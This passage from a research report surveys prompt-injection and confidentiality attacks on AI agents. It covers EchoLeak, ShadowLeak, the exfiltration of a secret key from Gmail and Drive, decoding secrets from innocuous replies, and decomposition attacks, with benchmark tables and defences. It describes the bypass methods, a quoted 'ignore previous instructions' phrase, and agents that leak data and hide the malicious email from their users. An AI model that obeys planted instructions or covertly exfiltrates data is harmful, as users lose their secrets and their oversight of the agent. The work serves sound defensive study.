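Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak prompt, but Greshake and colleagues found that such prompts worked when Bing Chat read them on a web page. Microsoft had apparently filtered what users typed but not the web pages.

These were demonstrations, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed. The mock applications returned prepared content, and an attack on a coding assistant became much less effective inside a larger program.

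### A malicious email and a file in the cloud

Evertz and colleagues measured how often one such attack works. They connected the two Llama 3.1 models from the secret-key game to Gmail and Google Drive. Control over the system was divided as follows:

- The user controls the request, which is simply to summarise an email.
- The attacker controls the text of that email and nothing else.
- The developer controls the system prompt and the choice of tools.
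- The user's cloud storage holds a file containing a four-digit number, labelled as a secret key.

The email tells the agent to find the file and send its contents to the attacker. The agent can do both without asking the user, who may never learn that anything went wrong. Evertz and colleagues ran each version of the test 100 times.

| Version of the test | Leaks, 8B model | Leaks, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
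| No instruction about confidentiality | 99% | 99% |
| System prompt forbids sharing confidential data or keys with third parties | 34% | 21% |
| Same system prompt, but the attacker adapts the email | 97% | 94% |

The first row mainly measures whether the models would follow instructions in an email, and they almost always did. In the second row, a general rule in the system prompt prevented most of the leaks, so both models could apply the rule to a file it didn't name. But the rule prevented almost no leaks once the attacker expected it.

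Evertz and colleagues adapted the email using translation and jailbreak techniques. Against the 70B model in the secret-key game, translation had worked 21 times in 100 and public jailbreak prompts only once. The much higher rate here suggests that a technique's success in a chat window poorly predicts its success through a tool, although the two system prompts also worded the rule differently. Evertz and colleagues also reduced the randomness of the models' output almost to zero, so the 100 trials of similar emails are less informative than they sound and mostly show that a particular attack works reliably.

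### Ten agents and four tools

One attack on one pair of tools might be a special case, so Evertz and colleagues also built a simulated office with email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage. They filled it with 64 ordinary entries, such as a breakfast appointment, and added one that contained a secret. They tested ten agents built from six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. All six models used ReAct, a prompting method in which a model alternates written reasoning with tool calls, and four were also tested in a version fine-tuned to use tools.

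The experimenters tested each agent with 20 arrangements of the tools. The agent had only one tool in four of them and all four tools in the other 16. In those 16, they varied which tool held the malicious text and which held the secret. The system prompt always forbade disclosing the secret.

Every agent sometimes leaked the key. A direct command to ignore previous instructions and reveal it worked 1% to 7% of the time on most agents, but 39% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B. The 14 techniques from the secret-key game multiplied these rates by anywhere from 1.3 (Llama 3.1 70B) to 8 (Gemma 2 27B). Fine-tuning for tool use usually reduced leaks a little.

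Llama 3.1 70B leaked nearly eight times as often as the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. Evertz and colleagues point out that the smallest models often struggled to use the tools at all. An agent that can't find a file can't leak it to an attacker, so the lower leak rate doesn't mean the small model is secure.

Evertz and colleagues then tried to isolate the effect of adding a tool. With the key in the system prompt and no tools, the 8B and 70B models had leaked it 14.6% and 22.4% of the time. When they gave each model one tool and moved the key into it, the rates rose to 20.3% and 63.0%. They conclude that even one tool substantially increases the risk.

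The result for the larger model isn't evidence about indirect injection, because in this test the attacker typed the malicious text as the user. It is closer to a visitor asking the clinic's website assistant to look something up in the staff files. Either of two simultaneous changes could explain the increase. The key moved from the system prompt, where it sat beside the order to protect it, to a tool's output. The attacker also now asked the model to fetch an entry and report what it contained, which is what developers train tool-using models to do.

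Model size doesn't explain the leakage well. In the same one-tool test, Llama 3.2 1B leaked 50.0% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 leaked 30.3%, though neither had a tool-free result for comparison. Evertz and colleagues suspect that developers train models to behave safely and to use tools in separate steps, which leaves gaps between the two. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

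They also conclude that agents, as currently designed, can't be safely deployed with access to sensitive information. The experiments are too narrow to show this for every agent. In the simulated office, the secret had a label, and the attacker knew what to ask for. A real service might filter the email or require the user's approval before sending anything. On the other hand, a real mailbox holds many secrets, and a real attacker can send more than one message. All the models tested were open ones from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial agents in late 2026, which developers train to resist injection.

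### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial product with several safeguards, made it vulnerable to the same attack. Copilot answers an employee's questions using the email and files that employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security built an attack called EchoLeak that needed only one email.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack on Copilot. The attacker had no account at the target company and couldn't query Copilot, but sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, the system retrieved that email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, Copilot put confidential details from its context into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details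 to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so a check on outgoing mail would have missed the theft. Displaying its answer triggered a web request that carried the data out. An agent therefore has Willison's third ability, communicating externally, if anything it writes can trigger a web request, even if it has no tool for sending messages.

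Microsoft had anticipated parts of this, and the researchers had to get past three safeguards:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Block incoming text that looks like commands to the assistant | The email read like a business request to its human recipient |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link |
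| List of approved sites | Stop the software from loading images from unknown sites | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch outside addresses |

The last two are conventional software controls that do not depend on what a model learned in training. Either one, if it had worked, would have prevented the automatic leak even if Copilot had followed the email's instructions completely. Those instructions also included not mentioning the email, so the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

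Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025. The details became public on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here means that it worked on a live product; Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

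Researchers have since found similar flaws elsewhere. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions made the agent collect sensitive data from the inbox and visit a web address that contained the data. The attack worked every time in controlled tests. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its own computers.

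*New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (SC Media, August 2026) reported an attack on Grok by Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa. While summarising a web page, Grok decrypted instructions contained in it and followed them, sending the user's chats and personal information to an outside address. The researchers believe filters miss such instructions because they check the text without decrypting it. Adversa had told the developer about the attack in June, but Grok was still leaking data when the story appeared. SC Media also mentions an attack from the same week in which Microsoft 365 Copilot revealed a password.

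All of these were demonstrations by researchers. Evidence of criminal use is growing but less detailed. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. These reports show that people are trying, but not how often they succeed or whether they have stolen any secrets.

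### How often do injections succeed in 2026?

Developers now publish the success rates of injection attacks in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Most of the rates below come from Gray Swan's test, which uses attacks collected in its public contests. The test's scenarios include data theft, destructive actions and unauthorised payments, so the figures cover more than leaked secrets.

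| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
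| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the figures for Opus 4.6, released in February, come from VentureBeat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results for both GPT models. The last two rows come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Claude and GPT results may come from different editions of Gray Swan's test, so small differences between the companies' results mean little.

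Repeating an attack makes it much more likely to succeed, though less so than if attempts were independent. If they were, 100 attempts on Opus 4.5 would succeed about 99% of the time, but the measured rate is 63%. This suggests that attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. The average is therefore a poor forecast for an attacker with one particular target.

The setting can matter even more than the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but when the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded more than a sixth of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through chat, but did worse when it came through tools and outside content.

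Indirect injection attacks are clearly succeeding less often. In OpenAI's internal tests, resistance to them rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, which cut successful attacks by a factor of about 18. OpenAI runs these tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so the improvement may be smaller for unfamiliar attacks. The 8.5% attack success rate on Gray Swan's outside test is a useful check, although that test allows 15 attempts.

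Anthropic's results for browser agents have also improved. Against an attacker that adapted over 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. As with FAR.AI's zeros, this doesn't rule out rarer weaknesses, which could exist in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios (at 95% confidence), and attackers look for them. OpenAI said in December 2025 that injection might never be fully solved.

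OpenAI also reports how often agents exposed data in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. Without a policy telling the agent when to ask the user for approval, GPT-6 Astra exposed data in 4.3% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 14.1%. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to 8.8%, while GPT-6 Astra's was 4.5%.

These results also suggest that resistance to jailbreaks doesn't guarantee resistance to injection. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,500 combinations, yet injections succeeded against the same model in an estimated 27.0% of cases within 15 attempts. The tests have very different standards for success, since a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in a domain and an injection only has to work once, but nobody could have predicted the injection rate from the jailbreak result.

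### When is an injection also a jailbreak?

Writers often blur the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". Reddy and Gujral, for example, list the DAN prompt as a prompt injection, although the user typed it to get forbidden answers. OpenAI's distinction, based on the attacker's aim, is more useful. In a jailbreak the attacker wants harmful help from the model, while in an indirect injection the attacker wants an agent to go beyond what its user requested.

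A practical test is whether the model would refuse the same request if the legitimate user made it openly. If it would refuse because the result is harmful whoever asks, an injection that obtains that result is also a jailbreak. If it would properly comply, the attack is only an injection. EchoLeak was an injection that caused a confidentiality failure, but it was not a jailbreak, because an employee may ask Copilot to gather confidential project details. Hidden text on a web page that got an assistant to explain how to build a bomb would be both an injection and a jailbreak.

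The adapted email in Evertz and colleagues' experiment is harder to classify. It used jailbreak techniques to get past a sentence in the system prompt, and it would not have needed them if the developer had deleted that sentence. It seems clearest to call this an injection that borrows from jailbreaks, because the name should depend on what the attacker obtains rather than on how the attack is worded.

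Training against injection blurs the line between injections and jailbreaks. GPT-6 Astra learned to resist instructions in outside content, so an email that takes control of it has overcome that training. Under a broad definition, every successful injection would therefore be a jailbreak. The narrower definition is more useful to the clinic, which needs to know whether a stranger's email can make its agent send out a file that the receptionist is allowed to send.

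## Can a model leak a secret without being jailbroken?

An agent can send private information to the wrong person even if nobody has attacked it. Suppose the receptionist asks the clinic's agent to write to a patient's employer, confirming that the patient was at an appointment on Tuesday morning. The agent writes the letter but also mentions that the appointment was for counselling, which the employer didn't need to know. The receptionist did not have to overcome a refusal, because writing to an employer is an ordinary task and the request was legitimate.

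A secret can also leak through replies that never mention it, because the replies may differ slightly depending on what the secret is. Better resistance to jailbreaks may not help with either problem.

### One fact too many

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) started a long line of tests for this kind of mistake. Its benchmark, ConfAIde, applies Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. In the hardest test, the model reads a meeting transcript in which three colleagues discuss a secret about a fourth, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and agree that the fourth mustn't find out. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The fourth colleague then joins, and the model has to write a summary for everybody or a to-do list for the late arrival. Despite instructions to preserve privacy, GPT-4 passed on the secret 39% of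 the time and ChatGPT 57%.

Those models are long out of date, and the test used only 20 transcripts. Still, the researchers also found that GPT-4 could tell which facts were private in general but not when it was all right to share them, which helps explain the failures. When asked how sensitive various types of information were, GPT-4 gave ratings that correlated well with people's (0.8). The correlation fell to 0.1 in stories where one character had to decide whether to share a friend's secret to help someone else.

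Assistants now carry memories from one conversation to the next, so they have far more facts that they could reveal in the wrong setting. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with ten invented people, each with an average of 147 remembered facts on subjects such as health, money and legal troubles. The model gets all of a person's facts and has to write a message on their behalf, for instance to a landlord or a loan officer. A fact may be essential in one message and inappropriate in another. GPT-5 labelled the facts as essential or inappropriate for each message, playing three people with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.

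They report *completeness*, the share of necessary facts that the messages include. They also report the *violation* rate, the share of facts that appear where they don't belong at least once, in any task, over five drafts of each message. The first four rows of the table come from their tests. The last four come from Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which gives results on the same benchmark for models from 2026, including Meta's Muse Spark.

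| Model | Violations (lower is better) | Completeness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.1% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.9% | 58.1% |
| Muse Spark | 78.3% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.9% | 70.5% |

The violation rate is a worst-case measure, because a fact counts as a violation if it appears in even one draft that should omit it. A rate of 82.9% therefore doesn't mean that most messages give away most facts. The average fact should stay out of about 26 of a person's tasks, so with five drafts per task it has about 130 chances to appear. If it had an independent 1% chance of appearing in each draft, it would count as a violation with probability $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. At the same 1% rate, a message with about 84 facts to leave out, which is the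 average, would include just under one of them on average.

The violations build up with use. After one task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of a person's facts where they didn't belong, and after 40 tasks it had leaked 9.6%. Running each task five times raised this to 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts on different runs of the same prompt. It usually chose the right subject but included too much detail. A message to a financial aid office, for example, needs some financial facts but not all of them. Some errors were stranger, such as telling a landlord, in a message about a lease, that the writer's nursing licence had been suspended.

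When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to put privacy first, violations fell, but so did completeness. They suggest that training for helpfulness may be part of the cause, since a model can look helpful by sharing everything it has. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) supports this with evidence that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it worse at leaving out private memories. One weakness of the Mireshghallah benchmark is that GPT-5 both supplied the labels and was one of the models tested. The problem also extends beyond invented people with long memories. In simulated office work, Fu, Qin and colleagues found violation rates from 15.8% to 50.9% (*CI-Work*).

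Meta's tests also suggest that resisting attacks and sharing appropriately are different skills. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads material containing an attacker's instructions, single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, the lowest rate of the four models Meta compared, and 2.0% of the time against GPT-5.4. On CIMemories, Opus 4.6 had the most violations and GPT-5.4 the fewest. Someone who chose the agent most resistant to injection would therefore have chosen the one that overshared most, though four models are too few to establish a general pattern.

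A model may also reveal a private fact that nobody told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. In a third, the user finds a directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Each detail is harmless alone, but together they show that the user is going to counselling, and where and when.

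They built 288 such cases, stored the conversations in six memory systems, and then set an ordinary task that didn't require the private fact. The model was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. A small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, still stated the fact in full in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when it had the complete conversations. They counted a case only if the model stated the fact in at least two of three attempts. A filter that checked each conversation for sensitive statements would have found nothing to remove.

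### Guessing a secret from harmless replies

In all of these tests, a leak means the reply states the fact. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, by Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, examines whether a reply can give away a secret without stating or hinting at it. A model computes its next token from everything in its context, including the secret, so the secret might slightly change which numbers the model picks, how long its replies are or how it phrases them.

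They describe the attack as a *predicate inference game*. A predicate $\phi$ is a yes-or-no question about the context $c$, such as whether the clinic's door code starts with a 4. The game goes like this:

1. A challenger picks a model and a context, and keeps the context hidden.
2. The attacker sends a prompt from an allowed set and sees the model's reply, up to $k$ times.
3. The attacker guesses yes or no, and wins if the guess matches $\phi(c)$.

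The attacker does most of the work before the game. They write contexts of their own, containing secrets that they chose and therefore know, and collect the public model's replies. From these, they estimate how probable a reply $r$ to a prompt $p$ is if the answer is yes ($b = 1$) and if it is no ($b = 0$). During the game, they calculate

$$L_b = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(r_i \mid p_i, b)$$

for both answers and choose the one with the higher value. One reply may favour an answer only slightly, but the evidence multiplies. If each of ten replies is 1.5 times as probable under "yes" as under "no", all ten together are about 58 times as probable.

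Nobody can list the probability of every possible reply, so Fairoze and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, the *decoder*, to predict the secret's digits from replies. They trained a separate decoder for each of eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The system prompt contained the secret, a random number, and an order not to reveal, hint at or encode it. The user's prompts were harmless tasks, such as listing random numbers, writing a recipe or making up a quiz.

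As a check, they also asked the models for the secret directly. None revealed it in 160 simple requests, 20 per model, so the decoder could recover numbers that these models wouldn't state on request. The test was too small and simple to show that the models would withstand a determined attacker like the ones in the study by Serpa and colleagues.

| Length of secret | Best results | Expected by guessing |
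|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | Always recovered from six of the eight models | 10% |
| 2 digits | 100% recovered in full from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | 82% recovered in full from Claude Opus 4.6, 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits correct for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% of digits |

These are best cases, using whichever prompt and decoder worked best for each model. The two-digit task is also a little easier than it sounds, because there are only 100 possible numbers and every number in the test had also appeared in the decoder's training data. The 82% is more impressive because the decoder hadn't trained on the codes it had to recover. It came from an adaptive attack, which adjusts each request to the digits inferred so far. With fixed prompts, the rate for Opus 4.6 was 44%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, switching from fixed prompts to the adaptive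 attack lowered the rate from 44% to 23%.

The same decoders did almost no better than guessing when the researchers trained them on data with the secrets shuffled, so the signal seems to come from the replies and not from a flaw in the training procedure.

### How avoiding a number gives it away

Fairoze and colleagues think that the main cause is *suppression*. A model that has orders to protect a number tends to avoid writing it, even where it would be harmless, as in a list of random numbers. They measure this as

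$$1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}}$$

where $P(\text{secret})$ is how often the secret turns up among the $N$-digit numbers that the model writes. The result is 0 if the secret appears as often as chance predicts and 1 if it never appears.

Suppose a model picks numbers from 00 to 99 evenly at random, except that it never picks its secret, 42. After 500 picks, the chance that any other number is still missing is about $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%. On average, fewer than one of the other 99 numbers will be missing, so the attacker can almost identify the secret just by checking which numbers are missing. Real models pick some numbers more often than others, so the attacker needs a decoder that has learned each model's tendencies.

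A missing four-digit code is much harder to notice. After 500 random four-digit numbers, about 95% of all possible codes are missing anyway, so the decoder must rely on something broader than the absence of one code. The first digit leaks most easily. For eight-digit secrets, the best decoder always got it right on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Perhaps models also avoid numbers that start with the same digits as the secret, which would explain how an attacker can work out a code from left to right.

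Several other experiments support suppression. When the context contained other numbers of the same length, the decoder could recover only the protected one. Opus 4.6 wrote the protected number 2 to 11 times less often than the others, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it. Across the eight models, suppression and leakage rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But most of that correlation comes from the contrast between models that leak and models that don't. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secret more than Opus 4.6 but leaked less.

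The wording of a confidentiality order can affect how much of the secret the decoder recovers. With a long, formal policy, the decoder got 64% of the digits right for Opus 4.6. With a one-line request to keep the number private, it got 5%, below the 10% expected by chance. Its accuracy fell from 62% to 17% for GPT-5.4 but stayed between 66% and 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro whatever the wording. The decoder had trained on only one of the wordings, so it might have missed a different signal in the others. But casual wordings also produced very little suppression in Opus 4.6, as the theory predicts. In *Just Ask*, a longer warning made system prompts harder to extract by asking. If both results hold up, a forceful order makes a secret harder to extract by asking but easier to decode.

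Suppression probably explains only part of the leakage. Fairoze and colleagues took 178 real users' prompts, gave six of the models a one-digit secret, and deleted every digit from the replies before analysing them. A decoder that used only the meaning of the remaining text still recovered the secret from Opus 4.6 61% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the length of the reply was the best clue. A missing number can't explain either result. They also tested OLMo 3, an open model, at each stage of its training. With a two-digit secret, the decoder's uncertainty had already fallen from 6.64 bits to 2.91 before the model had any training as an assistant, and later training reduced it to 1.37. A model at that early stage might leak by repeating the number rather than by avoiding it.

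### Would this work on the clinic?

The attacker has to know how long the secret is, because the decoder predicts a fixed number of digits. The instructions also have to name the protected value, because a general order to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid and leaves the decoder nothing to read. The clinic's assistant meets both conditions, since door codes often have four digits and its system prompt names the code.

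Other conditions make the attack harder. Lists of random numbers leaked by far the most, while recipes, stories and ordinary conversation revealed almost nothing about a two-digit secret. An assistant that only answers questions about the clinic would be unlikely to provide such lists. The attacker also has to know which model the clinic uses, and that model must not be a resistant one. With secrets of four digits or more, the decoders did no better than chance on GPT-5.4 nano, and on Grok 4.1 Fast they had some success only with the first digit. All of these models are from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may leak more or less.

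Surrounding the secret with other material can also weaken the signal. When the researchers moved a two-digit number from an explicit "secret code" into a personal file full of other numbers, the recovery rate fell from 49% to 1% for GPT-5.4 and from 38% to 3% for Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro was unaffected, at about 60%. With four digits in the same cluttered file, the rates were 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and 1.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those are 30 and 115 times better than guessing, but a long way from 82%. (The clutter may not explain the whole difference, since Opus 4.6 reached only 1.4% in the least cluttered version of this test.)

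Preparing the adaptive four-digit attack on Opus 4.6 would take 200,000 queries and cost about $5,000. That is more than a burglar would pay to get through one staff door, but the attacker pays only once and can then use the decoder on anyone who has deployed the same model. The clinic would never see the training queries, because they go to the public model.

The clinic might worry more about its patients' records than its door code. Fairoze and colleagues tested this kind of leak with one person's profile from CIMemories. They checked whether a decoder could tell from an ordinary message which of 15 memories Opus 4.6 had in its context when it wrote the message. In one case, the model wrote an email about the user's productivity at work. The decoder correctly detected a memory that the user had read two books about adoption, though the email never mentioned them.

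Overall, the decoder detected 64% of the memories that were present, but it raised a false alarm for about 32% of those that weren't. When made as cautious as a judge that looks only for stated facts, it found 14% of the memories, compared with the judge's 8%. This is real leakage, but an employer could rarely learn anything reliable about one patient from it.

*Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports a similar leak, in which the attacker also sends only harmless queries but uses a weaker *surrogate* model to recover information from the stronger target's replies. With black-box access, the attack succeeded up to 80% of the time on models that accept images as well as text, and its success rate rose with more queries. With grey-box access, which lies between black-box and white-box, it succeeded up to 100% of the time, including on text-only models. These are best cases on different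 tasks, so they can't be compared with the digit results, but they are some evidence that inadvertent leakage isn't limited to one team's decoder.

An attacker who can insert instructions doesn't have to rely on accidental traces. Fairoze and colleagues also used prompt injection to make a personal assistant encode a nine-digit US Social Security number in an innocent-looking feature of its reply. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model gave the number when asked directly. But in 69 of its 70 trials, Opus 4.6 wrote the number in plain text while working out how to encode it, so the hidden channel was mostly unnecessary. This attack takes control of the model's behaviour, so it is weaker evidence about leaks in ordinary use.

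### The door code in bits

Leaks that build up over many replies are easier to measure in bits. If a secret is equally likely to be any of $K$ values, it carries $\log_2 K$ bits of information. The clinic's code has 10,000 possible values, so it carries 13.3 bits. An attacker who learns the first two digits has 100 candidates left, or 6.6 bits.

The attacker is still missing half of the information at that point, but has far fewer codes to try. At ten seconds per attempt on a keypad that never locks, trying all 10,000 codes takes almost 28 hours, while trying the remaining 100 takes less than 17 minutes.

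Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, connect the size of such leaks to the number of queries that an attacker needs. They use *mutual information*, $I$, which here means the average number of bits that one reply reveals about the target. To identify one of $K$ equally likely secrets with a probability of error of at most $\varepsilon$, the attacker needs at least

$$N \geq \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

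queries. For the door code, with a 10% chance of error, the top of the fraction is about 11 bits. If each reply leaks half a bit, the attacker needs at least 22 replies. If each leaks a twentieth of a bit, they need at least 220. A limit on the number of messages per visitor would therefore matter a good deal in the second case and hardly at all in the first.

This is a minimum, and a real attacker may need many more queries. Kaneko and Baldwin also give a simpler formula, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$, as a lower bound, but it can't hold in every case. If a reply perfectly revealed the answer to a yes-or-no question, it would leak one bit and one query would be enough, but the simpler formula gives a minimum of about seven for an error rate of 1%.

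The experiments covered seven models and included both system-prompt extraction and jailbreaks. For attacks that adapted to the model's replies, the number of queries needed was inversely proportional to the leak per query. An attacker who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Seeing the probabilities of the answer's tokens cut this to about a hundred, and seeing the model's full reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

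Jailbreaks and leaks are different kinds of problem, even though one formula covers both. The experiments measured how much a reply revealed about whether the attack had succeeded, and an extraction counted as a success only when the model printed most of its prompt. They didn't measure how many bits of a secret leak through harmless replies. The target also differs. The door code is fixed before the conversation starts, so clues about it add up. A jailbreak has no hidden fact of that kind, and learning that an attempt failed helps the attacker only if it suggests a better one.

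### Forbidden answers from permitted questions

Harmful knowledge can also leak in pieces. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* that someone who wants to scam elderly people can ask a model which scams are common and how people come to trust a stranger, instead of asking how to run a scam. A worried relative might reasonably ask the same questions, and a model should probably answer them.

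They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A *security adversary* tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, as in an ordinary jailbreak. An *inferential adversary* tries to learn something forbidden from the model's outputs, whether or not any single output is forbidden. In their *decomposition attack*, a small language model breaks a forbidden question into permitted ones, asks a larger model each of them, and combines the answers.

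To test this, they used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. They kept 744 questions that safety filters flagged as dangerous, and recorded how much probability the small model gave to the correct answer before ($p_0$) and after ($p_1$) it consulted the larger one. They call the gain *impermissible information leakage*:

$$\text{IIL} = p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

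With logarithms to base 2, an attacker who goes from 10% to 90% confidence in the right answer gains 2.85 bits. One who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% also becomes nine times as confident, but gains only 0.03 bits because they still don't know the answer. The first factor, $p_1$, causes this difference.

The decomposition attack gained more information than a version of the jailbreak method PAIR and set off the filters less often. It also worked on a model that had gone through *unlearning*, training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. A test that measured how often the larger model gave a forbidden reply would have missed much of this, because the attack was designed to work without one.

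How much this matters outside the test is uncertain. The experts who wrote the questions didn't consider them dangerous in themselves, and choosing the right answer from a short list is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project. The attacker also has to know which questions to ask, and a novice may not, although a capable model could presumably help. The attacking models in the experiment had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so today's models could do better, but newer target models may also be better at recognising a suspicious series of questions.

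### Does this bring the two threat models closer?

Jailbreaks and confidentiality failures looked different partly because evaluators graded a harmful reply in one case and searched for a known string in the other. An inferential adversary defeats both methods by combining replies that each pass the check. A better test for both kinds of attack is to measure how much the attacker has learned by the end.

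But the replies leak information for different reasons. In a decomposition attack, the model openly gives the attacker true, useful information in each reply, and would give the same reply to anyone. In the digit experiments, the replies never mention the secret, but the attacker learns about it from small distortions that exist because it is in the context. A forceful order to protect the secret can make these distortions larger.

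The attacker's initial knowledge also differs. Glukhov and colleagues subtract what the attacker already knew, which may be a lot, whereas a visitor to the clinic starts with almost nothing. The decoder also needs a short list of possible secrets. Fairoze and colleagues haven't tried it on open-ended text, such as a doctor's notes, and their method of reducing a secret to yes-or-no questions doesn't work if the number of possible values is unlimited.

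The closest match to a decomposition attack is probably the case Yang and colleagues describe, in which harmless facts together reveal a private one. Suppose the clinic's agent tells an employer the date of a patient's appointment, and later gives the same employer a phone number for questions about it. Each message might be appropriate on its own, but if the number belongs to the counselling service, the employer now knows what the appointment was for. To prevent this, the agent would have to consider what the employer already knows, just as a model facing a decomposition attack would have to consider what the attacker has already asked.

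## Which defences stop which failure?

A developer who wants to stop a chat model from giving out weapon instructions can train it to refuse more reliably or put a filter around it. The clinic can use the same defences for its door code, and it can also move the code somewhere the model can't access. Nobody can do that with a model's knowledge of chemistry.

### More safety training

A developer who learns of a new jailbreak can add examples of it to the training data, each paired with a refusal. This often helps. Qi and colleagues nearly eliminated forced-opening attacks on Llama 2 this way. But sometimes the attack still works if it is made longer. After Anil and colleagues trained models against many-shot jailbreaks, attackers could still succeed by adding more examples to the prompt.

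The main drawback is *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Even a low rate matters, because nearly all requests are harmless. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a model wrongly refuses 0.5% of the rest, it refuses about 50 harmless requests for every dangerous one it receives.

For secrets, training can teach at most a general habit of guarding the prompt. *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) tested this on an assistant that answered questions from documents in its prompt. The attacker first added a request for the prompt's contents to an ordinary question, then sent a second message complaining that the model had forgotten to comply. Across ten models, the complaint raised the attack's success rate from 17.7% to 86.2%.

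They then fine-tuned a small open model, Phi-3-mini, to refuse more than 1,300 examples of such requests. The attack worked 95.5% of the time before the fine-tuning and 97.2% after. They suggest that the dataset was too small, or that the requests looked too innocent for the model to recognise. One small model from 2024 is weak evidence, but the second explanation would apply to any model.

### Ranking instructions by source

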